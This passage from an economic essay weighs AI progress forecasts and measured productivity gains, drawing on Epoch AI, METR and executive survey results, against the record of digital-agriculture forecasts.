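| AI researchers' median in December 2024: AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 |
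| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked predictions made one year ahead and found that the median forecast was close on most tests. Forecasters expected a best score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 40.7 percent. The one large miss was a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62 percent and AI reached 82 percent. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Forecasters seem to do well over one year but underestimate progress over longer periods, because the improvement compounds.

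These results do not contradict the farm record. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do and revenue measures what customers pay, whereas the farm forecasts that failed were mostly about what users would gain. The tools' capabilities rarely fell short. Spreaders followed their prescription maps, for example, but the maps often added little profit.

Revenue is a little closer to benefit, because customers who keep paying presumably get something for their money. But $100 billion of revenue is less than a tenth of one percent of the more than $110 trillion of goods and services the world produces each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep 30 percent of the value they create, the share Goldman's analysts assumed for sellers of farm technology, the total value would be about $330 billion, or 0.3 percent of world output. So even if forecasters were far too cautious about the companies' sales,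 the gain to everyone else could still be far below 7 percent.

Todd's scoring includes one forecast about the wider economy, which is the question closest to the one that farm forecasts got wrong. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

The record of digital agriculture is therefore a reason to discount claims about how much better off AI will make its users, but not claims that AI will be able to do something by a certain date. Todd's results suggest that AI may gain such abilities sooner than claimed.

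### What users have gained so far

AI has produced gains on single tasks that would be large for a farm tool. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced workers gained about 30 percent, while the most experienced gained almost no speed, much as the best-run Kansas farms gained little from precision tools.

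Users can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In the first half of 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. It increased their time by 19 percent, but afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Surveys that ask farmers whether a tool raised their yields could be wrong in the same way.

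That result was soon out of date. In a later round that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, although the margin of error included no gain. Many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the round probably missed some of the largest savings. No farm tool went from a measured loss to a probable gain in under a year, which supports the view that machinery changes too slowly to serve as a reference class for software.

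Executives reported much smaller gains across whole companies. *Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. A gain on one task has a smaller effect on a whole company's productivity. If support calls are a tenth of a firm's work and AI speeds them up by 15 percent, the firm's overall productivity rises by about 1.3 percent, which an executive could easily miss.

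The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. If that pace held for a decade, the total would be nearly 5 percent, well above Acemoglu's estimate and below Goldman's. Like farm-input dealers, executives are making forecasts about their own businesses. If they are as optimistic as the dealers were in 2022, the decade's gain would be only 0.6 times as large, or about 3 percent.

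A range of 3 to 5 percent would discount Goldman's 7 percent by roughly a third to a half, much less than the farm record would suggest for a forecast of gain. The lighter discount seems right because trials have already measured large gains on some tasks and models have improved since the executives answered the survey. The best score on FrontierMath, for example, more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026. But the range rests on what executives believe, and the programmers METR studied were wrong even about their own working hours. The executives' forecast at least includes a quantity and a date, so repeating the survey in early 2029 can test it.
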